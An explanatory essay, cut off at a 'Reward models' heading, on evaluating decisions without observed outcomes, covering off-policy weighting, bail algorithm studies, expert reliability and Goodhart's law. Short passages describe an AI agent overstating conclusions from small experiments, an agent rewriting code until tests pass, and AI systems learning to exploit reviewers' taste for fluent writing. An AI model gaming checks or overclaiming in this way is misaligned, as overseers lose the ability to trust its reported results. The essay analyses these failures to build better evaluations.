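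### Reweighting old decisions

*Off-policy evaluation* uses records of decisions made under one rule to estimate how another rule would have done. The standard method, *inverse propensity weighting*, gives a past decision more weight the less likely the old rule was to make it.

Suppose a bank earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $4,000 on each default. It has been lending to every low-risk applicant and to a random tenth of high-risk applicants. It wants to know what it would earn by lending to everyone.

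| | Low-risk | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of approval under the old rule | 100% | 10% |
| Loans made | 100 | 10 |
| Repaid | 95 | 7 |
| Defaulted | 5 | 3 |
| Profit on these loans | $75,000 | −$5,000 |
| Weight | 1 | 10 |
| Estimated profit from lending to all | $75,000 | −$50,000 |

Lending to all 200 applicants would earn about $25,000, far less than the $70,000 the bank earned from 110 loans under the old rule. High-risk applicants are half of all applicants but only 9% of borrowers. Each high-risk borrower therefore represents ten applicants, so the bank should multiply their combined loss by ten. Applying the average profit of $636 per loan to all 200 applicants would give about $127,000, which is too high because it assumes that only 9% of them are high-risk.

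To see why this works, take one applicant whose loan would earn *r* and whom the old rule approves with probability *p*. If the bank approves him, it records *r* and divides it by *p*. If it doesn't, he counts as zero. His expected contribution is

*p* × (*r*/*p*) + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *r*.

The probability cancels, so on average each applicant contributes exactly what his loan would have earned. When the new rule also leaves something to chance, the weight becomes a ratio:

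weight = chance that the new rule takes the action ÷ chance that the old rule took it.

An estimation method that is right on average can still be far off in a particular case when a few records carry most of the weight. The estimate would be $75,000 if one more high-risk borrower had repaid, and −$25,000 if one more had defaulted. A rarer case can shift the estimate much more. If the bank once lent to someone of a kind it approved one time in 200, and he defaulted, his loan alone would subtract $800,000.

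The *effective sample size* shows how serious this is:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size for the 110 loans is 200² ÷ (100 × 1² + 10 × 10²), or about 36, so they give an estimate roughly as precise as 36 equally weighted loans would. Adding the one loan with a weight of 200 would reduce it to about 4. Analysts often cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate more stable but biases it.

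### Cases that the records can't cover

If the bank has never lent to students, *p* is zero for them and the weight would be 1/0. Any estimate for students must then come from an assumption, however many other loans the bank has on file. The method requires *overlap*, meaning that the old rule had some chance of taking every action the new rule would take.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that overlap often fails when experts choose, since some defendants may not be eligible for bail. As a remedy, when experts consistently reject a certain kind of case, the analyst assumes that those cases would have gone badly. This assumption may be sensible for training a new tool, but using it to check the experts is circular, because it presumes that their unanimous decisions were right.

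The weights also depend on knowing the old decider's reasons. Suppose 20 of the 100 high-risk applicants had a letter from an employer, which nobody recorded, and the bank's officers approved half of those 20 and none of the other 80, rather than choosing at random from all 100. The table would look the same, but the bank could learn nothing from the ten loans about the 80 applicants without letters.

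Judges often have this kind of information. They may read a police officer's account of the arrest, or hear from a lawyer about the defendant's job and family. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring this information leads to misleading evaluations of the algorithms that might advise or replace judges.

### Correcting a prediction with weights

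A *doubly robust* estimate starts with a predicted outcome for every case. It then uses the weights only to correct the prediction, in the cases where the outcome is known:

estimate = predicted outcome + weight × (actual outcome − predicted outcome).

Suppose the bank's model predicts a loss of $1,000 on each high-risk loan, or $100,000 for all 100 applicants. For the ten loans the bank made, the model predicted a loss of $10,000, but the bank lost $5,000. The correction therefore adds 10 × $5,000, which brings the estimate to −$50,000, as before.

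Suppose the bank wrongly believes that it approved one high-risk applicant in five, so it uses a weight of 5. Weighting alone would give −$25,000. If the model correctly predicts an average loss of $500, the correction is zero and the doubly robust estimate is still −$50,000. But if the model predicts $1,000 and the weight is still 5, the estimate is −$75,000. The method gives the right answer on average if either the predictions or the weights are right. Its estimates also tend to vary less than those from weighting alone, because a large weight multiplies only the model's error. Unrecorded letters from employers would bias both the predictions and the weights.

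### Long sequences and AI systems

When a decider makes a series of decisions, the weight for the series is the product of the weights at each step. Suppose an old AI agent chose between two options by tossing a fair coin at every step, while a new one picks the first option 75% of the time. Each step then has a weight of 1.5 or 0.5, and each additional step reduces the effective sample size, the equivalent number of equally weighted records, by a fifth. Ten thousand records therefore give an effective sample size of about 1,070 for ten-step tasks and less than one for fifty-step tasks.

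Analysts can avoid this by evaluating each step separately. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) did this for an AI health coach, treating each conversation turn as a separate decision. The largest weights stayed manageable, and capping weights at 50 affected at most 0.29% of them. But the paper does not claim to give an unbiased estimate of the coach's long-term value. For example, advice that earns a good rating today might put the user off next week.

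A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, so even a single answer is a long sequence. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested 13 methods of comparing language models on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. With ordinary weighting, the effective sample size was below 1% of the number of records. Stabilising the weights raised it above 80%, but the method still ranked pairs of models correctly only 47% of the time, about the same as chance.

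Their explanation is that a high effective sample size shows only that no small group of records dominates the estimate. The old model had seldom written the kinds of answers that the new models would write. When a new model differed meaningfully from the old one, only 19–49% of the old model's answers fell in the range typical of the new model. A rater should measure the overlap between the models' answers directly, because the effective sample size can be high even when overlap is lacking.

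For language models, it is simpler to give the new model the old prompts and grade its answers. Landesberg and Narayan calibrated a cheap AI judge against a small set of more expensive grades, and it ranked pairs correctly 94% of the time. Checking a few expensive grades for each model also exposed a deliberately unhelpful model that the calibrated judge had overrated. Because the expensive grades came from GPT-5, the 94% measures agreement with another AI model rather than with people.

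Generating new answers to past cases helps only if someone can grade the answers directly. A bank can use a new model to re-decide old loan applications, but it still can't see whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

Records of AI agents may come from an unknown mixture of models and settings, which makes it impossible to calculate how likely the old agent was to take each action. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) trains a simulator on the records and runs the new agent inside it. *OTROPE* (2026) also doesn't need the old model's probabilities, and is designed for cases where human grades are scarce. A simulator avoids the problem of weights that grow very large, but its predictions of what follows an action that no old agent took are guesses.

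### The New York bail study

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, asked whether an algorithm could decide better than judges whom to jail. They had records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and trained the algorithm on those whom judges had released. To compare the algorithm with the judges, they used differences in leniency among judges to whom the court assigns cases more or less at random.

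Suppose a lenient judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants and 12 of them fail to return to court, while a strict judge releases 70 and 9 fail to return. The algorithm selects ten more defendants to jail from the 80 the lenient judge released. Because all 80 were released, we know which of them failed to return and don't have to estimate it. If six of the ten were among the 12 who failed to return, jailing the ten would leave 70 people free and reduce the failures to 6, three fewer than under the strict judge.

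The study's best-known results come from a simulation covering all defendants, which suggested that the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. "Crime" here is measured mainly by failure to appear in court, the risk that judges had to consider under New York law. The simulated gains also held for violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve gains while reducing racial disparities.

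The comparison with lenient judges is more convincing than the simulation, but it can test only the algorithm's decisions to jail people whom a lenient judge released, not its decisions to release people whom even lenient judges jailed. For that second group, the study had to predict outcomes from similar defendants who went free. If the judges had seen warning signs that weren't in the files, these predictions would be too favorable. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls the lenient-judge method heuristic and analyses more formally what can be learned from differences between judges.

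A judge's decision is also more complicated than a choice between jail and release. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* explains that a judge may set an amount of bail, which the defendant may or may not pay. A simulated decision to jail someone therefore has no exact equivalent in such a system.

Judges may not follow an algorithm's recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges in their study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other judges did better than the algorithm, so banning overrides would also prevent some good decisions.

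### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, tested what happens when a real judge sees a risk score. The Public Safety Assessment uses a defendant's age and criminal history to rate the risk that he will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. In Dane County, Wisconsin, it came with a recommendation either to demand cash bail or to release him on a signed promise to return. Court staff gave the judge the score only if the case number was even, which made the choice of cases essentially random.

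| | Without the score (943 cases) | With the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signed promise | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Failed to appear | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The score made little difference overall. But decisions could have improved without changing the averages much, if the judge released more of the right people and fewer of the wrong ones. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) therefore looks at two kinds of error: releasing someone on a promise that he breaks, and demanding bail from someone who would have kept such a promise.

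The trial can show whether the score made unnecessary bail more common, even though nobody can count the unnecessary bail decisions. The share of defendants who would keep a promise to return is unknown, but it should be the same in both groups because assignment was random. The share who were released on a promise and returned was 51.6% without the score and 51.1% with it, so unnecessary bail was about 0.6 points more common with the score. Mistaken releases also rose with the score, from 23.1% to 23.3%.

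In this simple calculation from Imai and colleagues' counts, the total error rate was 0.8 percentage points higher with the score (standard error almost 4 points). Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement in their more refined analysis.

They also asked how accurate the decisions would be if they were based on the score alone, which the trial never tested. The difficult cases are those in which the score recommended release and the judge demanded bail, about 7.4% of cases when she saw the score. The score was right in all of these cases if every defendant would have returned, and the judge was right in all of them if none would have. The difference between their error rates could therefore fall anywhere in a range up to about 15 points wide, twice 7.4%.

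The result was still informative because, in most disagreements, the judge released people for whom the score recommended bail, so their outcomes could be observed. Relying on the score alone would have led to unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judge's decisions did. A large language model also did worse than the judge, though newer ones may do better.

This is compatible with the New York study, which simulated a different algorithm in a different court. But it shows that an algorithm's success in one simulation is weak evidence that another tool will work elsewhere. The Wisconsin evidence is also limited because it comes from one county and interim data. The rate of failure to appear is about 30% in Imai and colleagues' data, but 18% in what Ben-Michael and colleagues call a slightly updated version. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarised the final report for the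 county in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, but the 2025 published version of Ben-Michael and colleagues' paper still uses the interim data.

According to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), the county began printing the score for all eligible defendants in custody in January 2020, long before the planned two-year follow-up of outcomes was due to end.

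### Reporting a range

The economist Charles Manski showed how to calculate the range an outcome rate must fall in when some outcomes are missing, without guessing them. Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 105 of those released, or 15%, fail to return to court. If the judges had released everyone, the number failing to return would be between 105, if all 300 jailed defendants returned, and 405, if none did. The failure rate would therefore be between 10.5% and 40.5%. The range is 30 percentage points wide because 30% of the outcomes are missing, so more cases would not narrow it if judges kept jailing the same share of defendants.

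Assumptions can narrow the range. If the jailed defendants are at least as risky as the released ones, the rate is at least 15%. If they are also no more than twice as risky, it is at most 19.5%. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) does something similar for bail by supposing that a hidden factor affects both the judge's decision and the defendant's behaviour. A reader who finds an assumption too generous can then see how much the result depends on it. A single estimate requires stronger assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes that there is overlap and that outcomes are missing at random after accounting for the recorded facts.

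A *natural experiment*, in which chance or an arbitrary rule changes the decisions, can also narrow the range. If the same court randomly assigns 1,000 similar defendants to a judge who releases 900, and 144 of them fail to return, the range for releasing everyone becomes 14.4% to 24.4%. Researchers also compare people just above and just below the score at which a recommendation changes, but this comparison is informative mainly about people near that cutoff.

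### Randomizing on purpose

A decider can also create the missing records by taking the rejected option in a random sample of cases. Suppose a bank rejects 10,000 applicants a year, and lending to them would lose an average of $500 each. If the bank approves a random 1% of them, it loses about $50,000 on 100 loans, and each loan has to represent 100 applicants. Approving 10% would reduce that to 10 applicants per loan but increase the loss to about $500,000.

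Spreading random decisions evenly across the actions can waste them. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which the new rule chooses among the ten actions most likely to succeed. With 1,000 records of actions picked uniformly at random, the estimates were often close to zero or one. Estimates from records that concentrated on more promising actions had much smaller errors. Planning such records requires some idea of which rule people will want to test later.

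In court, experimenting can harm people who didn't agree to it. Randomly jailing someone the judge would have released takes away his liberty to produce information for others, which is very hard to justify. Randomly releasing someone the judge considers dangerous puts possible victims at risk. But a court that never experiments may also do harm, by jailing harmless people for decades without finding out.

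Courts can reduce the ethical problem by randomizing only close calls, where the judge thinks the options are about equally good, and only to release people who would otherwise be detained. Dane County randomized whether the judge received the advice and left every decision to the judge. This was much easier to defend, but it left the performance of the score alone uncertain. A transplant service could hold a lottery between patients with nearly equal claims to a kidney, which would sacrifice little fairness and gradually show how different kinds of patients do.

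### Measuring what is missing

A decision's rating can start with overlap, the share of the new rule's choices that the old rule had at least a 5% chance of making. This rough cutoff keeps weights at 20 or below when the new rule is certain of its choice. A few large weights can still dominate the estimate, so the rating should also include the effective sample size.

The rater should then check whether the old decider recorded the reasons for each decision. A bank that approves applicants by random number can log the exact chance of approval, while a judge's file may leave out what persuaded her. To test for such gaps, the rater can have deciders judge some old cases twice, once from the full file and once from only the facts available to the analyst. If their decisions differ more than when they judge from the full file both times, the analyst's data are probably missing something important.

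The width of the range shows how much remains unknown without further assumptions. Suppose a new rule would release 80 of every 100 defendants, and judges released 74 of those 80. Six outcomes are missing, so the range for the number who fail to return is six points wide. If the court would adopt the new rule for a two-point improvement, that range may be too wide to show whether the rule achieves it.

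This calculation needs a best and a worst possible outcome. A defendant either returns to court or doesn't, but there is no known limit to what a rejected ten-year research programme might have discovered, so the funder would have to assume one.

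## When expert judgment can serve as the check

A funder that can't see what a rejected programme would have discovered will usually ask an expert. Courts, hospitals and software teams do the same when an outcome is missing, late or too noisy to use. The expert's opinion then serves as the check, so someone has to decide whether to trust it.

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to how accurate their judgment is. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes how Kahneman, as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler) reports only a modest correlation between people's claims to expertise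 and how well they later perform.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth suggested looking at the feedback an expert learned from. A learning environment is *kind* when feedback is accurate and plentiful and links outcomes to the judgements that led to them, and *wicked* when feedback is poor, misleading or missing.

Hogarth describes a physician in a New York hospital in the early 20th century who was known for recognising typhoid fever at a very early stage. He felt each patient's tongue before predicting typhoid, and the patients always developed it. He was infecting them because he didn't wash his hands. Every outcome seemed to confirm his skill, so more experience would only have made him more certain. A rater who compared his predictions with the outcomes would have given him a perfect score. The hospital could have discovered the problem by comparing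 the patients he examined with similar patients he never touched.

A later paper, *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015), compares the setting where people learn something with the setting where they apply it. Its example is a personnel manager who has seen how past employees' test scores related to their work and now uses the test to choose new employees. The table gives the paper's six cases, with a comparable example for each. The first two are kind and the rest are wicked.

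| How the two settings match | In hiring | A comparable example |
|---|---|---|
| Completely | The test predicts performance perfectly | A programmer learns which typing errors stop a program from running |
| Closely, apart from random error | The test predicts performance imperfectly | A forecaster learns which clouds bring rain |
| Some cases were missing during learning | The manager never sees how low scorers would have performed | A judge never sees what jailed defendants would have done |
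| Some cases no longer occur | Strong candidates have stopped applying, and the manager hasn't noticed | A reviewer learned to spot weak proposals by their clumsy writing, but applicants now use AI to polish them |
| Something distorts the results | New employees get excellent mentors, who improve their performance | The physician infects the patients he examines |
| Not at all | The manager judges candidates by their appearance | Trustees judge a fund manager by her confident manner |

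A kind environment can still be hard to predict. Hogarth and colleagues point out that with enough random noise, someone in the second row may predict worse than someone in the third. More experience reduces the effect of noise, but it may do nothing about a systematic mismatch. People seldom notice the mismatch, because they are typically unaware of the conditions in which they learn, as Hogarth and Soyer (2016) write in *Kind and Wicked Experience in Marketing Management*.

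### Two conditions for trusting an expert

Kahneman became known for studying errors of judgement. Gary Klein, also a psychologist, studied people such as fire commanders, who often choose a good plan at once without comparing it with others. They expected to disagree about expert intuition but found that they agreed on most points. Both concluded that a person develops skilled intuition only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the person has had enough practice, with rapid and clear feedback, to learn them.

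Nurses in neonatal intensive care seem to meet both conditions. In one study that Kahneman and Klein describe, nurses could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't explain how at first, but researchers asked them about particular incidents and identified a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Nurses also see many infants and soon learn whether their suspicions were right.

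A stock picker fails the first condition, since any public information that reliably predicted a share's price would already have affected it. A board member who funds ten-year research programmes may fail only the second. Research may well have regularities that would help her choose, but she will see too few results in her career to learn them.

The psychologist James Shanteau had already compared professions in this way. By Kahneman and Klein's account, his 1992 review found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors, among others. It found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges and intelligence analysts. The successful professions tended to have predictable outcomes, good feedback and a subject that stays the same while the expert examines it.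 *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) argues that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts partly because some had studied fields like physics and others had studied fields like clinical psychology.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at recognising signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and consider it the norm. *Expertise of Court Judges* (2010) also argues for assessing experts by the specific task. A judge's skill in applying the law of evidence is therefore little reason to think she can predict which defendants will return to court.

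### Measured records

Weather forecasters have some of the best records of any experts. They make predictions every day and see the results soon afterwards. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that when forecasters in Chicago gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained close to 30% of the time. Forecasters do less well with hail, according to research that Kahneman and Klein cite, perhaps because hail is rarer and they get less practice.

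Clinicians have often predicted less accurately than statistical rules. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and simple formulas predicted outcomes such as academic success or reoffending. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. A 2000 review covered 136 such comparisons, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. The rule did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. The rules were often wrong too. Kahneman and Klein take these results as evidence that people do badly when the cues are weak, which is a narrower claim than saying that clinicians lack skill.

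Lewis Goldberg found one reason for the gap in 1970. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality test profiles whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. Other people had diagnosed the patients independently. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted the clinician's answers from the test's 11 scales. Although the formula was derived only from those answers, it was almost always more accurate than the clinician on new cases, because it weighted each scale the same way every time and the clinician did not.

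A funder could use Goldberg's method on research proposals, because fitting the formula requires the reviewer's past scores but no outcomes. The formula would remove the reviewer's inconsistency but keep her prejudices. If the funder does have outcomes for many similar cases, it should fit a rule to those outcomes and check whether the reviewer does better than the rule.

Political forecasting is the best-known example of experts performing poorly. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected about 82,000 forecasts from 284 experts over almost 20 years. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert divided ten points among them according to how likely each seemed. In long-term forecasts, the experts were no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein concluded that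 the task was impossible because large historical developments are too complex to forecast.

### Forecasts over 25 years

Later results suggest that "impossible" was too strong. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored judgements that people had made in 1988 and 1997 about things that rarely change, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. In a reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock and colleagues say that the results undercut the common beliefs that specialists can hardly beat well-informed generalists and that accuracy declines the further ahead people look.

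Forecasters can look accurate when the events they forecast are rare. If 3 of 100 countries will acquire nuclear weapons within 25 years, someone who says no for every country will be right 97% of the time. Rarity alone can't explain why specialists beat generalists on the same questions, but it is a reason to compare any long-range record with a forecast of "no change". Few other long-range records are available to examine. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that older long-range forecasts are often too vague to score or depend on data that nobody kept.

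### Judging finished work

Checking usually means judging something that already exists, and people may do that well even if they predict badly. Few people can find a word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket", but everyone can see that "sky" is right once they hear it. Kahneman and Klein add that grandmasters could recognise the strength of a move by Bobby Fischer when someone led them through it, although they couldn't have found it themselves. Many of the successful experts on Shanteau's list, such as livestock judges and grain inspectors, also assess something in front of them. A poor forecasting record alone is therefore not a good reason to reject an expert as a checker.

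Judging a finished product can still involve prediction. Someone reviewing a scientific paper can check whether the conclusions follow from the experiments, but can only forecast whether the paper will matter in ten years. Similarly, a code reviewer can test whether a function works, but she is making a prediction when she says it will be "easy to maintain". The rater should have the expert answer the two kinds of question separately, and trust the answers to different degrees.

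Experts can disagree a lot even with the work in front of them. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Both figures can be true because most papers are rejected. If each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and they disagree on 25, each accepts about 12 that the other rejects, which is about half of the papers it accepts.

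### Experts grading AI research

Developers of AI research agents have used this kind of review as a test. In 2025, the developers of AI Scientist-v2 submitted three of its papers to a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues object that papers are now cheap to generate, so a developer can submit many and mention only the successes. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, someone who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

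Kirgis and colleagues propose a *shadow evaluation*. An AI agent works on the main question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question. They tried this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026, one on the "personas" of language models and one on detecting when data in tables no longer resemble a model's training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each paper, plus a separate budget for experiments.

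The authors rejected both results. On a scale from 1 to 6, the first paper scored 2 and the second scored 1, and the graders rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. The agents had completed all the engineering but drew broad conclusions from small experiments. In the second paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. A reader doesn't need to predict anything to see that this conclusion doesn't follow. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, they found similar failures.

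This is fairly strong evidence about these two papers but much weaker evidence about the graders' judgment. The graders knew that an AI system had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Both papers were also poor, so a grader who rejected everything would have given the same verdicts. The same problem affects the AI reviewer that the agents used on their drafts. It found many of the flaws that the experts later raised and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, but Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell whether it was recognising quality or just rejecting everything. A future test could include some strong papers by people and hide who wrote each one. The graders would then have to be specialists who had not worked on the original papers, since authors would recognise their own.

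Kirgis and colleagues also asked 12 of their co-authors to predict the results. Of the 11 who answered a question about technical obstacles, 9 expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, which didn't happen. On this point at least, inspecting the finished work was more informative than expert prediction.

### Validating an expert checker

A funder can test its reviewers before relying on them. For example, it can plant errors in sound proposals, such as a sample that is far too small. A software team can do the same with faults in code changes. Sara Schroter and colleagues ran a similar test on 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. They reported in 2008 that the reviewers found, on average, fewer than three of the nine major errors in the first test paper. The results for any one reviewer will be rough. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 errors, her true detection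 rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

A second test is to give the reviewer some proposals twice, several weeks apart and with identifying details changed. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, use a ratio for this:

score = discrimination ÷ inconsistency.

Discrimination is how much a reviewer's ratings vary between different proposals, and inconsistency is how much they vary when she sees the same proposal again. Both are *mean squares*, a standard statistical measure of variation. If one reviewer gives three proposals 40, 60 and 80 points, and later gives them 44, 56 and 84, her ratio of discrimination to inconsistency is about 100. Another reviewer also starts with 40, 60 and 80 but later gives 60, 50 and 70, so his ratio is 3.5. Someone scoring three proposals at random would get a ratio at least that high about one time in six, so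 the funder would need more proposals to tell whether he has any skill.

Weiss and colleagues tested the ratio on tasks with known answers. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.46 for 20 students doing mental arithmetic and 0.68 for 12 golfers putting towards a target. A low ratio is therefore a warning that a reviewer may be inaccurate, but a high one doesn't prove that the reviewer is right, because someone who scored every proposal by its number of pages would be perfectly consistent without judging its quality.

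The most informative test uses cases whose outcomes the funder knows and the reviewer doesn't. Suppose a reviewer reads 40 old proposals and gives 20 of them a 70% chance of success and the other 20 a 30% chance. If 14 of the first group and 6 of the second succeeded, her probabilities are well *calibrated*, meaning that they match the actual success rates. A reviewer who gave every proposal a 50% chance would also be calibrated, since 20 of the 40 succeeded, but his probabilities wouldn't help anyone choose between them. Her Brier score would be better than his, at 0.21 compared with 0.25. The funder should also score a simple rule for comparison, such as favouring applicants whose last project succeeded.

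Old cases are an imperfect test because the reviewer may remember how a famous project ended, and the funder has outcomes only for proposals it accepted. If no comparable case has a known outcome, the funder can still use the other tests, but it should record that nobody has compared the reviewer's judgement with outcomes.

### When experts agree

Having several experts review the same proposal is the easiest test to run, but its results are the hardest to interpret because disagreement doesn't always mean a lack of skill. When livestock judges rated the breeding quality of pigs, each judge's repeated ratings had a correlation of 0.96, but the correlation between judges was only 0.50. The judges may have weighted real qualities of the pigs differently.

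Experts can agree because they know the subject or because they were trained the same way. Weiss and colleagues found in experiments that people whose answers were close to the group's average also tended to be accurate. But Weiss and colleagues also point out that students who all round the numbers in a multiplication the same way can agree on a wrong answer. If the typhoid physician had taught ten students to feel tongues as he did, all eleven would have agreed, and the patients would have fallen ill as predicted. Paying the physicians to match each other's answers, as in reciprocal scoring, would not have revealed the mistake.

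A funder can test whether its reviewers agree only because they share the same training by adding reviewers who learned the subject in a different way. For a proposed cancer test, it might ask a statistician and a doctor who treats the disease, as well as biologists from the applicant's field. If the outsiders independently reach the same verdict for their own reasons, shared training is less likely to explain the agreement. If only the biologists are enthusiastic, they may know something the others don't, or they may all have learned the same mistake. The funder can look at past cases where the two groups disagreed to see which was right more often. Even people with different training may share a weakness for confident, fluent writing, which an AI system trained to win human approval could learn to exploit.

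## Whether the check holds when the decider optimizes against it

A reviewer who judges ordinary proposals reliably may stop doing so once applicants, or the AI systems that write for them, learn what she likes. So a rater who calls a decision checkable must also say who is making it. Tests that are good evidence about code from an engineer who ran them once at the end can be poor evidence about code from an agent that rewrote its program 500 times until it passed.

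*Optimization pressure* is how hard a decider searches for whatever passes the check. The decider doesn't have to be dishonest or even know about the check, because someone else can do the searching by picking whichever candidate does best on it.

### Choosing the highest score

Suppose a funder scores research proposals, and each score is the proposal's true quality plus an error. Quality averages 50 points and the error averages zero. Both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The score of a randomly picked proposal is right on average, but if the funder picks the proposal with the highest of many scores, it tends to get one that is both good and overrated. Quality and error vary equally here, so on average each accounts for half of the winner's lead over the mean score.

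The last column of the table changes one thing. Each proposal now has a one-in-1,000 chance of being worthless but outscoring every ordinary proposal.

| Proposals | Winning score | Winner's true quality | Share of the score that is error | True quality with rare worthless winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0% | 50.0 |
| 10 | 71.8 | 60.9 | 15% | 60.3 |
| 100 | 85.5 | 67.7 | 21% | 61.3 |
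| 1,000 | 95.8 | 72.9 | 24% | 26.8 |

With ordinary scoring errors, a larger pool of proposals always helps, though by less than the scores suggest. But if a rare kind of proposal is worthless and still scores highest, a pool of 1,000 gives a much worse result than a pool of 10, because the larger pool has a 63% chance of containing at least one. A rater who tested the scoring on 100 random proposals would have a 90% chance of not seeing one.

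### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Goodhart's law* is now better known in a later wording: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018), distinguishes four ways this can happen. The examples and remedies in the table are illustrations.

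| Form | What goes wrong | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses lucky errors | Trustees hire the manager with the best three-year return | Discount high scores |
| Extremal | The measure and the goal part ways at extreme values | Short code changes have fewer faults, but the very shortest leave out necessary safeguards | Trust the measure only in the range where someone has tested it |
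| Causal | Raising the measure does nothing for the goal | Careful engineers comment their code, but ordering careless ones to add comments doesn't make them careful | Run an experiment |
| Adversarial | A decider with other aims works to score well | A hospital judged by transplant survival turns away risky patients | Vary the check or keep part of it hidden |

Only the adversarial form needs a decider with its own aims. The heartbeat measurements in the CAST trial misled doctors even though nobody was gaming them. But a capable adversary can exploit the other three forms, so a check's existing weaknesses may matter more when the decider is stronger.

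### When only one task is measured

A check can do harm even if all its verdicts are correct. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) explains how this happens when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them.

Suppose an engineer puts effort *a* into adding features, which tests measure, and effort *b* into keeping the code easy to maintain, which nothing measures. She takes equal pride in both, and the company pays a bonus *B* for each unit of *a*. She chooses her efforts to maximize

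(6 + *B*)*a* + 6*b* − ½*a*² − ½*b*² − ½*ab*,

where the last term means that effort on one task makes effort on the other more tiring. Her best choices are *a* = 4 + 4*B*/3 and *b* = 4 − 2*B*/3. Without a bonus she puts 4 into each. With a bonus of 3 she puts 8 into features and 2 into maintenance, and with a bonus of 6 she stops maintaining the code.

If the program's value is *a* × *b*, it is worth 16 without a bonus, 18 with a bonus of 1.5 and nothing with a bonus of 6. The number of passing tests rises as the bonus grows. A small bonus helps here, but Holmström and Milgrom found that when tasks compete directly for the same effort, the best bonus for the measured task can be zero. They also suggested putting easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks into separate jobs, so that a strong reward for one doesn't draw effort from the other.

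### Reward models

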